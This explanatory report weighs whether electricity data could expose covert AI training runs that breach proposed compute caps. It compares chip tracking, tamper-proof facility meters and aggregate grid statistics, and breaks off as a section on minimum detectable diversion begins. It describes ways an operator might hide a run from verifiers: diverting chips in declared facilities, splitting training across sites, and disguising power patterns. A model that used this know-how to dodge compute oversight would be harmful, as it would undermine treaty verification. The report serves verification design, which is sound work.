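# Covert AI training hidden within commercial data-center electricity demand

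## What a hidden training run would use, and where it could hide

Covert AI training means secretly training an AI model in breach of an agreement that limits such training. No such agreement is in force, but several groups of researchers have drafted one, and most of the drafts cap the computation a developer may use for a single model. Governments are unlikely to sign a cap unless they can check that others comply. Electricity use looks like a good thing to check because training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and those chips can draw megawatts.

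Commercial data centers, however, already draw a great deal of electricity for lawful work, and they draw more each year. A developer who wanted to cheat might not need to build anything, because it could use chips and power in a known data center for an unreported training run. Whether electricity data could expose the run depends first on how much electricity it needs and whether that adds to what the building would have drawn anyway.

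### Training, inference and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that determine the model's output for a given input. To train it, chips run examples through the network, measure how far its output is from the right answer, calculate a small correction to every weight, and repeat. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, describes thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months.

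Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a basic arithmetic operation on two numbers. The Nvidia H100, the data-center chip usually used as a yardstick, can perform at most 989 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One H100 at its peak speed would need about 96 years to do that, so developers use many at once.

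The chips also need fast connections to each other. A large network does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the weights among many chips. After every update the chips must exchange results before any of them can continue, and one slow chip can delay all the others. This gives the operator good reason to keep the whole cluster busy day and night. Its power draw therefore stays roughly constant for weeks, apart from a rise and fall about once a second as the chips compute and then exchange results.

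Inference means running a finished model for its users. The weights no longer change and the chips exchange far less data than in training, so an operator can split the work among many small groups of chips. The workload follows demand, which tends to drop at night. Most of the drafts don't restrict inference on existing models, which gives a cheat an opening because the same chips can also be used for training.

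Fine-tuning, a form of what Scher and colleagues call post-training, trains a finished model further, usually to improve a particular ability. It tends to take far less computation than the original run, and it builds on the abilities the model already has. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, adds the computation used for fine-tuning to the original model's total. Scher and colleagues instead give fine-tuning its own lower cap, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody could stop people from using those published models, but stopping people from heavily modifying them seemed feasible.

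### The limits on paper

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits beforehand and get approval from inspectors. The ban is set slightly below the size of runs near the state of the art in August 2025, partly because nobody knows how large a run must be to become dangerous. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a cap meant to hold ability constant would have to fall about ninefold in two years, and the electricity needed for a hidden run would fall with it. They want to restrict research on algorithms as well, for much the same reason.

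Other proposals would allow far more computation than Scher's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight sets of proposals, gives the cap in that plan as 10^25 FLOP. It lists a cap of 10^27 FLOP for both a plan by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre, who also suggests limiting how fast anyone may run a finished model, at 10^20 FLOP per second. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists two thresholds lower than Scher's, 10^21 FLOP by Miotti and Wasil and 10^23 FLOP by Bilge. The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of a million, so a method that could catch a breach of the highest may be useless for the lowest.

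The thresholds already written into law, by contrast, have not banned runs for being too large. The review notes that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", and that a US executive order under President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP.

The two leading AI powers have not agreed on a limit either. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The passages from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents, but do not mention the size of training runs. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with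 AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also declared his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI. The question about hidden training is therefore whether electricity data could help enforce a cap if states did agree on one.

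### From operations to electricity

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something draws electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it draws over time. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion watt-hours, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a thousand GWh. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, so over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, it uses 130 × 2,160 = 280,800 megawatt-hours, or about 0.28 TWh. The power line has to carry the 130 MW, and the 0.28 TWh would enter the annual statistics.

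The conversion from the size of a run to its electricity takes one line:

energy = total FLOP ÷ sustained FLOP per second per chip × power per chip

Chips run below their peak speed in training because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A reasonable figure for an H100 is 4×10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its maximum. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 10^24 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. Assuming 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including its share of the server's power, the run uses roughly 900,000 kilowatt-hours, or 0.9 GWh. Energy use scales in proportion to the amount of computation, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 9 GWh and 10^27 about 0.9 TWh.

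The table applies this to the proposed limits. The third and fourth columns assume the developer spreads the run over 90 days, and the last column assumes a newer chip.

| Size of run | Role in the proposals | H100s needed for 90 days | Power draw | Energy on H100s | Energy on Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) | 3 | 4 kW | 0.009 GWh | 0.005 GWh |
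| 10^23 FLOP | ban on post-training (Scher and colleagues) | 32 | 42 kW | 0.09 GWh | 0.05 GWh |
| 10^24 FLOP | ban on training (Scher and colleagues) | 320 | 0.42 MW | 0.9 GWh | 0.5 GWh |
| 10^25 FLOP | ban on training (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 3,200 | 4.2 MW | 9 GWh | 5 GWh |
| 10^27 FLOP | ban on training (Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues) | 320,000 | 420 MW | 900 GWh | 500 GWh |

Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, fills many of the data centers operating in 2026. In round figures from its specifications, a Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second and accounts for about 1.8 kW of its rack's power. At the same 40% of peak, it uses about 45% less energy than an H100 for a given run. That saving is small next to the thousandfold gap between a cap of 10^24 and one of 10^27, and it depends on who can buy the chips. TechRadar reported that the H200 was the most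 advanced Nvidia processor open to Chinese buyers under an export license. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the H100 column is still about right for a run on licensed chips in China.

Other assumptions change the result by more than the chip generation does. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed, and would use half of that peak. Each H100 then sustains about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 10^24 FLOP takes under 0.4 GWh. Their draft closes the low-precision loophole by counting every operation in full, regardless of precision. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kW per chip instead of 1.3 kW, which lowers the energy by almost a quarter. The 1.3 kW figure excludes cooling and power-supply losses, and a site that uses 20% more energy for them would need about 1.1 GWh for the same run.

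Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy extra computation uses on a single chip. They ran a fixed burst of declared work within a 10-second window and added increasing amounts of matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of training. Energy use rose almost perfectly linearly with the added work. Each extra operation used 0.77 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) with 16-bit numbers and 0.53 with 8-bit integers. At 0.77 picojoules, 10^24 operations would use 0.21 GWh, a little under a quarter of the H100 estimate.

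Much of that gap is expected. The chip in the experiment did nothing but multiply, while the H100 figure covers a whole server whose chips use less than half their computing capacity. The experiment also separated out the baseline power that the chip draws in any case. Including it raised the 16-bit figure by 0.39 picojoules per operation, to about 1.16. So a secret run on a chip that was already switched on can add much less electricity use than ordinary accounting would assign to it, and a verifier looking for extra consumption has to look for that smaller amount.

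### An undeclared site, or a declared one put to another use

Treaty drafts usually start by requiring a list of chips and the facilities that hold them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have 120 days to place every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a facility it has reported to the treaty's technical body, and would update the register of chips at least every 90 days. A **declared facility** is a data center whose existence and permitted uses its operator or its state has reported under an agreement. A verifier, such as an inspectorate or the other government, checks that the operator keeps to those uses. The threshold of 16 follows from the caps on training compute. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

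Someone who wants to break the rules can build or keep a site that is not on the register, or use one that is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) draws roughly this distinction, between unauthorized data centers and unauthorized AI development, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats finding the chips and checking what known chips are doing as separate goals. The tools also differ. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests using inspections to find undeclared clusters, and using cameras to make sure that nobody removes or tampers with chips in known data centers.

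An undeclared site is an **added load**, meaning demand for power that would not exist without the secret run. Somebody has to supply that power, and in principle the load appears as a new customer or as a known customer whose use has jumped. Larger sites are easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten put a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of H100s) at about 10 MW. A classifier working from satellite images found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed every one below it. Power records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers in the world are above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, while a load of 0.1 MW is one among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

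By the table's figures, an undeclared site that breached a cap of 10^27 within 90 days would draw about 420 MW, and it is hard to imagine an intelligence service overlooking it. A site that breached a cap of 10^24 in the same time would draw 0.42 MW, far below the point at which the satellite method stopped working. Counting chips would also be unlikely to reveal the smaller run, which needs only 320 of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

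**Diversion** is the use of chips and power in a declared facility for a run that the operator did not declare. Suppose a declared facility holds 100,000 H100s, draws 130 MW and is permitted to run existing models for customers. If its operator moves 1,000 of the chips to a secret run, that run passes 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days and uses about 1.3 MW, or 1% of the site's power. With 10,000 chips, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in the same time. To exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the operator would have to use the entire site for more than nine months, and customers would notice the lost service before any inspector noticed the run.

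The run need not add the full 1.3 MW to the site's demand. If the 1,000 chips were already serving customers, the run replaces that work and the site draws about as much power as before. The permitted computing that stops or shrinks to make room is the **displaced work**. If the chips were idle, the run adds less than 1.3 MW, because idle chips also draw power. Diversion can therefore add anything from no load to most of what a separate site would use, depending on what the chips would otherwise have been doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, an October 2026 paper on power meters, examines one form of diversion, in which training is hidden inside inference that the operator had declared.

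Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the harder problem. They argue that as caps fall, finding small unknown facilities becomes intractable first, whereas a verifier can always check the chips in a known facility individually and, as a last resort, have the building shut down. That is plausible, but it assumes a verifier with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring hardware attached to the chips. For a verifier with only electricity data, a diverted run may be harder to detect, because it can leave the total load unchanged, while an undeclared site adds a new load.

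## Three views on whether electricity data can expose a diverted run

Researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements disagree about how useful electricity data would be against an operator who diverts chips. Some think the data are too coarse and would track the chips instead. Others want every declared facility to have a meter that the operator cannot tamper with. A third group would use electricity data as a tip-off, alongside satellite images, customs records and whistleblower reports. Most of this literature is about finding secret sites and mentions diversion only in passing, so some of the arguments apply to diversion only by extension.

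### Follow the chips

The pessimists start from **aggregate grid data**, meaning electricity figures that combine many customers across a country, region or utility. To find a data center in a utility's records, a verifier would look for a load that is high, steady and almost the same at night as by day. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers fit this description. Smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical works and large hospitals all run around the clock. Cryptocurrency miners are perhaps the closest match, because they also run buildings full of computing hardware without a break. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. A utility would notice a new 10 MW load, but it could not tell from the load's size alone that the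 customer was training AI.

The problem is worse at smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison at three site sizes. The third column is calculated from the H100 speed used earlier, 4×10^14 FLOP per second.

| Size of site | Continuous load | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Data centers of at least that size worldwide | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
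| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 3 days | 335 to 1,325 | cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip plants, paper mills, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | 29 days | between 1,325 and 30,000 | hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 10,000 to 30,000 | millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

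The data-center counts come from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who warned that they had probably missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. Verifying a cap of 10^24 FLOP is hard because a site with 1,000 chips could break it in a month while drawing about as much power as a large hotel. The same site would need about 79 years to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A verifier who only had to enforce the highest cap could ignore small customers, unless many small sites worked together.

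That possibility is the main reason Scher and Thiergart give for tracking chips rather than searching for data centers. Engineers have been developing distributed training, which lets separate sites train one model together while exchanging much less data than a single cluster would. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could then use 20 sites with 5,000 each. They argue that a government set on breaking an agreement could afford to split the work this way even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site.

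More efficient chips would reduce the power demand further. Performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate computing that needs 6 MW now would need about 2.3 MW in two years. Under the lower caps, a cheat would not need the 20 sites, because a single cluster of 5,000 H100s, running at the speed in the table, would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days.

Scher and Thiergart's other reasons are more practical. A rule that obliged every state to reveal its medium and large data centers would cover buildings that run classified government networks, and governments would resist inspections there. Inspectors would also spend much of their time in buildings with no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity went to work other than AI. AI's share will have grown since, but the argument holds as long as a good part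 of the industry does no AI work. Inspectors would need to find out how many AI chips each building holds and what the chips are doing, so a verifier might as well begin with the chips.

Chips also have few makers. By Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 factories produce the ones that matter for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, that three companies make the fast memory used with them, and that only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier could count chips as they leave the factory and track each one to the building where it will be used. Cameras could then confirm that it stayed there. A verifier might also locate future chips by how quickly they respond to signals from servers around the world, though the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

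A register of chip locations would miss a diverted run because it does not show what each chip is computing. For known data centers, Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for chip time. The operator logs what each chip did, and the verifier checks the log, for instance by using a data center that both sides trust to re-run a sample of the jobs. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned run.

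Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. A covert training run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 694,000 of them, or a third of 1%. To rule out such a run, the operator's log would have to leave less than that share of the hours unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart accept that most ways of checking what chips do would make it hard to show that a log is this complete.

They also doubt that a verifier facing a well-resourced state could tell from power readings what kind of job a chip is doing. They think it might work if the operator gave the verifier temporary access to its code, because the verifier could then learn what power readings each permitted job produces. They are more hopeful about physically restricting the chips to groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links would carry text for customers, which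 takes up little bandwidth, but not the updates that chips must exchange in a large training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect checks inside known facilities to keep working as caps fall, and they count power and network measurements taken outside the chips among those checks. They are pessimistic about using electricity data to find undeclared sites, but that pessimism carries over to diversion only when a verifier has nothing but aggregate grid data. The utility already knows about the declared facility and expects it to draw 130 MW, so it has no reason to investigate when it does.

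### A meter that the operator does not control

If regional figures are too coarse, a verifier can measure closer to the chips with a **facility meter**, which records the power that one data center, or one part of it, draws. Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham make a detailed case for such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, much of it about trust.

A verifier could learn what a data center is doing from chip logs, taps on the network between chips, or staff who agree to talk. Each method depends on something or someone under the operator's influence, since the operator owns the chips and pays the staff. A meter clamped around the incoming power cable avoids this dependence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same three researchers, applies this test of independence from the operator to more technical proposals. Monitoring software on the chips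 would need tamper-resistant hardware that does not exist yet, and cryptographic proofs of training need the operator's cooperation. Power monitoring is harder to evade because every operation a chip carries out uses energy, whatever the software reports.

Verifiers could probably have meters soon, too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that engineers might need only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install verification hardware that sits outside the chips. New monitoring functions inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. The estimate for hardware outside the chips mainly concerns network equipment, which is more complex than a power meter.

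Simplicity matters politically because each side will want to know what the other's device really does. Nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a state might reasonably fear that its rival had hidden something inside, but both sides could take a meter apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) suggests that the data center's owner could open a random sample of the measuring devices to check for unauthorized functions, an idea borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

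They also expect that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data center. Measuring each chip might mean altering the servers to fit thousands of small devices between the chips and their power supplies. Even with meters on the building, inspectors would have to confirm that no hidden cable supplies the chips and look for **on-site generation**, which is power produced at the data center that does not pass through the utility's meter.

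Operators have trade secrets to protect, and states have other secrets as well. A meter on the building's supply records only the total power drawn by thousands of chips, perhaps ten times a second. Harack and colleagues judge that coarse power readings reveal very little about the computation behind them. Sensors close to the chip can reveal much more, since researchers have worked out the design of models from the magnetic field around the chips that ran them. The building meter reveals less because it is farther from the chips, so an operator can more easily agree to it.

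Kimpson and colleagues look for the **iteration cadence**, the once-a-second rise and fall in the power draw of chips that train in step. Chips answering unrelated questions from thousands of customers have no shared rhythm. So if an operator moves chips from serving customers to training, the building's power draw will begin to pulse, even if its total electricity use for the day stays the same.

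In simulations, their method caught nearly all the training runs that an operator made no effort to disguise, and the most effective disguises made training much more expensive. They do not claim that metering makes it impossible to hide a run. For a treaty, making it expensive might be nearly as good, because a secret run that needs twice the computing is easier to find by other means and less tempting to start. They also concede that their evidence comes from a model of a data center and that their method responds to any regular pulse, whatever the cause.

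The same researchers are much less hopeful about total energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that power measurements alone only loosely limit how much computing could be hidden, though the limit tightens a great deal if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. Their case for metering therefore depends on how the load varies over time, and on the verifier being able to install an instrument at someone else's building.

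### One check among several

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues, describes ten ways to check compliance. It classes energy monitoring as one of the "national technical means", an arms control term for methods that a state can use without the other state's permission. The verifier can monitor passively, by obtaining data about the grid (through espionage if necessary), or actively, by measuring activity on the grid with its own devices.

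The verifier then estimates how much energy reached a data center, converts it into an approximate number of operations, and judges whether the site is larger than the agreement allows. Wasil and colleagues add in a note that a known data center drawing more electricity than its reports suggest might be a sign of unauthorized training, which is a case of diversion. Suppose the operator of the 130 MW site reports work that accounts for 250 GWh over 90 days, but the verifier finds that the building used 280 GWh. At about 0.9 GWh per 10^24 FLOP, the unexplained 30 GWh would be enough for a training run of roughly 3×10^25 FLOP.

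Their precedent is from economists, who have compared China's reported growth with its energy use because factories and shops can't expand much without using more power. Where reported output grew much faster than energy use, some suspected that officials had exaggerated the growth. The comparison is useful to a verifier because it doesn't require help from the people who compile the growth figures. But it is a fairly blunt test, because an economy that moved from steelmaking to services would show a similar gap even if its figures were accurate.

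Wasil and colleagues write that, when the method is applied to AI, coarse measurements may catch only large violations and detailed consumption data will probably be hard to get. They call the method plausible in theory but unproven in practice.

They make up for this by combining methods, since each has gaps that another may cover. Customs records could show whether a region with strange electricity use had also been importing AI chips. Energy data could help where satellite images fail, since a concealed building still needs power. Despite their doubts about grid data, Koopmanschap and Barten agree that it can complement satellite images. The two sources are independent, so using both narrows the list of suspects more than using either alone. Five of the eight sets of proposals they compare include power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites.

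Electricity data mostly keeps this supporting role in later statements. In 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed using coarse information about the grid to check whether a state had left data centers out of its declaration, but they did not think power data could do much more. They wrote that even detailed readings from equipment inside a data center could not yet reliably show what kinds of jobs were running, including when the operator was not trying to hide anything.

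In the treaty draft of the same year, Scher and colleagues use electricity to decide where to send inspectors. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, so the authorities can visit any facility with abnormally high power use. The electricity record doesn't have to be conclusive, because inspectors can confirm on site that the facility is a data center. This works much better for an undeclared site than for a diverted run. At a declared facility, inspectors already know they are visiting a data center, and they still have to work out what its chips were doing in the preceding weeks.

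These two groups differ on how willing states would be to hand over the data. Scher and colleagues think an international body could get electricity data more easily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. Harack and colleagues treat a detailed picture of a state's grid as strategically valuable. They suggest a sealed comparison, in which the state enters its declared grid, the verifier enters its own estimates, and a secure system reports only whether particular claims are true. Even this could leak information, since a verifier could choose its estimates so that the answers exposed part of the grid, and the state could learn how much the verifier already knew. The disagreement matters less for diversion, because the verifier needs consumption data only for buildings it already knows about and doesn't have to search the whole grid.

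### Where they disagree

Some researchers have co-written work on more than one side. Aaron Scher co-wrote the case for tracking chips, the draft treaty under which unusual electricity use would lead to a visit, and the report by Harack and colleagues. Baker co-wrote both papers on power measurement and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposes six layers of verification. Much of the disagreement is about five questions that evidence could at least partly settle.

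Nobody can tell a secret run from chance if its electricity use falls below the **noise floor**, the error and unexplained variation in the data. The chip trackers think that the runs they worry about fall well below it, while Wasil and colleagues hope that large violations rise above it. Both could be right about different caps on training, since those in the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 1,000.

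A diverted run may not change a site's total electricity consumption if it only replaces permitted computing. Comparing the building's consumption with its operator's reports would then expose the run only if the operator honestly reported that the displaced work was not done. How busy declared facilities normally are therefore matters a good deal.

It is unclear whether the shape of the load can identify training when total electricity use doesn't change. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could reliably determine the type of job from power data. A year later, Kimpson and colleagues reported that they could detect one type, training that keeps many chips synchronized. The later work may have made the earlier judgment out of date, or its results, which came from a simulated data center, may not hold in a real one.

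Passive monitoring relies on data that utilities and governments already record. Detecting a pulse that lasts about a second requires more than one meter reading per second, whereas a monthly electricity bill gives one number for about 2.6 million seconds. If the only available data are that coarse, the advocates of chip tracking are right by default, however good the detection method is.

Scher and colleagues treat unusual power use as a reason to visit a site. A verifier that could not send inspectors would have to decide from the power data alone whether to accuse another government. It would need to know the **false-alarm rate**, the share of compliant cases that a test wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a verifier that tested 1,000 compliant sites once a day would get about ten false alarms a day.

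## How large a run could be lost in national and regional electricity data

Whether a secret run can be distinguished from random variation depends on how precise the electricity figures are. The best case for a verifier is that all of the run's electricity use adds to existing demand. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, then adds about 0.9 TWh to the statistics, or 420 MW for 90 days. If a verifier could not find that run in aggregate grid data, it could not find one of the same size that partly replaced other computing.

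### How much electricity data centers use

The most widely quoted totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA expects about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption at data centers built mainly for AI rose 50% in 2025.

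The 70 TWh rise averages about 0.19 TWh a day over the year. The electricity for a run of 10^27 FLOP therefore equals less than five days of the industry's growth, compared with a little over an hour for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about seven minutes for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

Other totals are much higher. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), an annual compilation from a professional body, uses data from the market-research company S&P Global and gives 788 TWh for 2025. The United States accounts for 313 TWh of that and China for 206 TWh, together about two-thirds. The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab). Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts US consumption at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and growth in 2025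 at 22%. That implies about 234 TWh for 2025, though part of the figure is a projection because the report's main shipment data ended in the third quarter.

| Estimate | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, IEA | 415 | 485 | 17% |
| World, Energy Institute | 658 | 788 | 20% |
| United States, Smith and colleagues | 192 | 234 | 22% |
| United States, Energy Institute | 249 | 313 | 26% |
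| China, Energy Institute | 171 | 206 | 20% |

*Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* (Evans and Nam, 2026) calculates from the Energy Institute's figures that data centers accounted for 2% of global electricity use in 2025 and 15% of that year's growth in use. In China, the 206 TWh is about 2% of the 10,575 TWh generated.

### How analysts make the totals

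Most operators don't publish their meter readings, so nobody calculates these totals by adding them up. *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's paper for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centers. The review found that only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's, and only Google revealed how much its AI hardware used.

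Analysts therefore build the totals from the equipment up. Smith and colleagues begin with market-research counts of the servers and AI chips shipped to the United States. They add each year's shipments to the existing stock and remove equipment that has reached the end of an assumed lifetime, which is five years for AI servers. For each type of server they then calculate:

average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

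Utilization is the share of a server's computing capacity in use, averaged over the year. The servers' annual energy use is the average power per server times the number of servers times the 8,760 hours in a year. The analysts add storage and network equipment in a similar way, then multiply by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate this ratio at 1.145 for US facilities with AI equipment in 2024, so cooling and power losses add 14.5% to the computing equipment's electricity use.

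Some of these inputs rest on measurements, but the utilization figures are based largely on expert opinion. The 2024 edition of the Berkeley Lab report assumed an average utilization of 40% for servers running AI models for users. Industry experts then told the researchers that the real figure was probably much lower, because operators install enough servers for the busiest hours and many are lightly used the rest of the time. The 2026 edition assumes utilization will reach only 20% by 2030. Smith and colleagues say there is still no verifiable data to settle the question.

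Assumptions about server utilization and idle power can have a large effect on estimates of total data-center electricity use. For example, a server rated at 10 kW that draws 7 kW when working and 2 kW when idle averages 4 kW at 40% utilization and 3 kW at 20%. Idle power is also uncertain. Smith and colleagues assume it is 20% of rated power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but some experts suggested it could be as high as 50% where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. With 5 kW of idle power, the same server would average 5.4 kW at 20% utilization.

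Counting the chips is not much easier. Market researchers do it partly by dividing sales revenue by an estimated average price. Companies such as Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips and rarely disclose how many they install. For lack of better data, Smith and colleagues assign all of the world's custom chips to the United States, although they note that Google rents out computing time on its chips in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

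A total made this way contains no meter readings that a secret run could raise. The estimate would be the same if a developer trained a secret model on chips that the analysts had assumed were serving customers, or on chips missing from the shipment records. The calculations below therefore favor the verifier by treating these totals as imprecise measurements of actual consumption.

### How far the estimates disagree

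Nobody knows the true total, so the best available test of the estimates is to compare several for the same year. Smith and colleagues report that most outside estimates of US data-center consumption in 2023 fell between roughly 150 and 200 TWh, but the Energy Institute's figure was 232.5 TWh. Berkeley Lab has also lowered its own estimate for that year. Its 2024 report put consumption at 176 TWh, according to *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. The new edition has consumption growing 14% to 192 TWh in 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. The researchers attribute the reduction to lower counts of shipped chips and new assumptions about how much power AI servers use.

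The Energy Institute's estimate of US data-center electricity use in 2024 is 57 TWh, or 30%, higher than the one from Smith and colleagues. It leaves out server rooms and other very small sites that Berkeley Lab includes, which should make the Energy Institute's figure lower. Cryptocurrency mining might explain some of the gap. Smith and colleagues exclude it, and the Energy Institute's notes on the data do not mention it. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has power figures for 101 of the 137 mining sites it identified, and those 101 would use about 90 TWh a year at full capacity, which is more than the gap. The Energy Institute's 2024 total for the world is 59% above the IEA's.

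Estimates that agree can also be wrong in the same direction if they rest on similar assumptions. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025 to data centers. Total US demand rose by about 2% to 4,195 TWh, an EIA figure given in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* (2026), so data centers added about 40 TWh. Smith and colleagues estimate almost the same rise, 42 TWh, using a method they describe as broadly consistent with the IEA's. The Energy Institute's estimate is higher, at 64 TWh.

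A 2022 review of 258 estimates of data-center energy use, cited by the Belfer Center, found systematic flaws in the methods, especially in the availability and transparency of data.

The estimates agree better on growth rates than on levels. The two growth estimates for the world differ by 2.7 percentage points, and those for the United States by less than 4. An analyst who overestimates consumption by the same proportion every year will still get the growth rate right, so a verifier would do better to watch for unexpected growth than for unexpectedly high consumption. Even so, 2.7% of the IEA's 2024 world total is about 11 TWh, enough for 12 runs of 10^27 FLOP.

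Forecasts vary much more than this, in large part because forecasters don't know how many chips companies will buy or how heavily they will use them. In 2024 Berkeley Lab expected data centers to use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028. The 2026 edition of its report gives 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030, or 521 to 843 TWh. For the world in 2030, one S&P Global scenario reaches 1,550 TWh, while the IEA projects 950 TWh. When a verifier checks consumption in 2028, analysts will have estimates for that year, with errors more like those in the estimates for 2024.

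Berkeley Lab's ranges are also unsuitable as error bars because the lab calculated them by setting every uncertain assumption to its highest or lowest value at once. Smith and colleagues call this a stress test and think it unlikely that all the assumptions would go to the same extreme. The range matters, though, if a verifier uses the forecast as a baseline. If US data centers used 700 TWh in 2030, that would be 51 TWh above Berkeley Lab's central forecast, but the excess would not be evidence of secret training because 700 TWh is well inside the range.

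### The smallest run that would show

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error. The **minimum detectable diversion** is the smallest diversion that a given measurement would detect at stated rates of missed cases and false alarms.

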